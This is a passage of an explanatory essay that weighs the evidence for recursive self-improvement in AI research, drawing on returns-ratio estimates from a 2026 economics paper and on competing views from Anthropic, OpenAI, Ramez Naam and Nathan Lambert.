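If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and nothing else changed, the index would gain an extra 7 points a year. That would be hard to miss after a year, but after two months the extra gain would be little more than one point, about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8. A new model also takes months to develop, so the models of September 2026 may have benefited little from research that Claude led in August. The index's straight-line rise is therefore fairly good evidence that the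 feedback was weak in 2025, but much poorer evidence about the second half of 2026. Some feedback could also have been offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, for instance if ideas were getting harder to find.

Growth in computing is partly a feedback loop too. A better model brings in revenue, which pays for chips, which are used to train a better model. Cunningham and his co-authors think this is obviously happening already at individual companies. The loop doesn't require AI to do any research or write any code. But revenue pays for only part of the growth in computing, since investors supply most of what the laboratories spend.

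### How strong the feedback is

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also tries to estimate whether AI's contribution to research is large enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or computing. In this feedback loop, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises models' capability by about 4.5 index points, which makes researchers more productive, and they then improve the algorithms further. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a returns ratio of 1 for research effort. The loop can then sustain acceleration only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research productivity, or raises it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's researchers, for example, would have to become 15% more productive just by switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8.

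No one has directly measured how much research output rises per point. The paper makes a rough estimate from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If research output rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, it rose by about 9% per point. On this estimate, the equivalent returns ratio is 0.56, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to raise research output roughly tenfold.

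The choice of index matters less here than it does on a graph. If Epoch AI halved the size of each point, doubling efficiency would add nine points instead of 4.5, but each point would have to add only half as much to productivity. The following variations change the other assumptions, which matter a great deal.

| Assumptions | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 9% | 15% |
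| Output doubled instead of quadrupling | 4% | 15% |
| Only labour became four times as productive, and labour is a third of research input | 3% | 15% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 17% | 15% |

The assumptions in the second and third rows weaken the feedback, and both are plausible. METR's survey found at most a doubling, and the paper notes that labour is only one part of research. The fourth row puts the loop above the threshold, but this may be misleading, because the gain needed would rise again if research effort also grew faster than threefold a year, as the surge in OpenAI's coding agents suggests.

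The last row is the most worrying, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower, so much of any gain must have come later. Cunningham and his co-authors also think the gain per point is increasing, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR (2026), a short note on the paper, two of them describe the estimates as "very loose" and a first draft.

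A loop could also cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Cutting that process's computing to a tenth reduces the total by 45%, and cutting it to a hundredth reduces the total by 49.5%. After a burst of rapid progress, the process that AI can't improve uses almost all the computing. The paper's term for such a burst is "growth spurt".

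*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, suggests where a spurt might occur. Agents can cheaply try thousands of changes to a prompt or a scaffold and keep the ones that work. The first and largest stage of training is harder for them to improve, because testing a change at full scale takes a long time and a lot of money. Cunningham and Shetty say that research by agents will sustain itself if, without human input, each generation improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. Whether a loop passes this test depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Time horizons of one, two, four and eight hours pass because each gain is larger than the last, even though this is ordinary exponential growth. The same models might gain an equal number of points each time on Epoch AI's index, and would then fail the test.

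### Competing interpretations

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Whether he is right depends partly on the definition. METR notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential or to run without people. AI clearly does feed back into AI research, but the published measures don't yet show that the feedback is strong enough to do either.

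His company, Anthropic, is more cautious in its own report, which says that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading for a stage where AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results. It also concedes that its exponential curves may turn out to be S-curves, though it has not seen them start to flatten. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

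The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, agents were taking on more work without getting better at the kind of task that matters most for the feedback loop. That would fit the gap between coding activity and releases. But one company's set of tasks is a narrow test, and agents could still speed up research by doing more of the work they can already do.

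The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps to improve itself, but doubts that the gains will compound. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. He thinks an explosion requires a closed loop, larger improvements in each round and no loss of efficiency, and he expects friction to undermine all three.

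Lambert's first source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. The second is that each additional agent adds less. A researcher might find useful work for three or four agents, and some people could manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to try the same things. The third is that people will still decide who gets computing resources worth billions of dollars.

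The first two seem stronger than the third, which Lambert considers minor. A shortage of ideas for tasks would matter less if models learned to choose tasks well, and Anthropic's tests of judgement suggest they are slowly improving at this. Copying the same approach is harder to overcome because it lowers the value of every additional agent.

Lambert's forecast also depends on the scale. If he means that progress is linear in index points, his forecast matches the trend since 2024, which is exponential growth in equivalent computing. If he means that each year will add the same amount of equivalent computing, the index should flatten sharply. After a year in which equivalent computing rose tenfold and the index gained 15 points, the index would gain only about 4 points the next year and 2.5 the year after. It has not flattened like this so far, but Lambert expected a year or more of rapid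 progress before the friction became obvious, so the index for 2027 and 2028 will be a better test.
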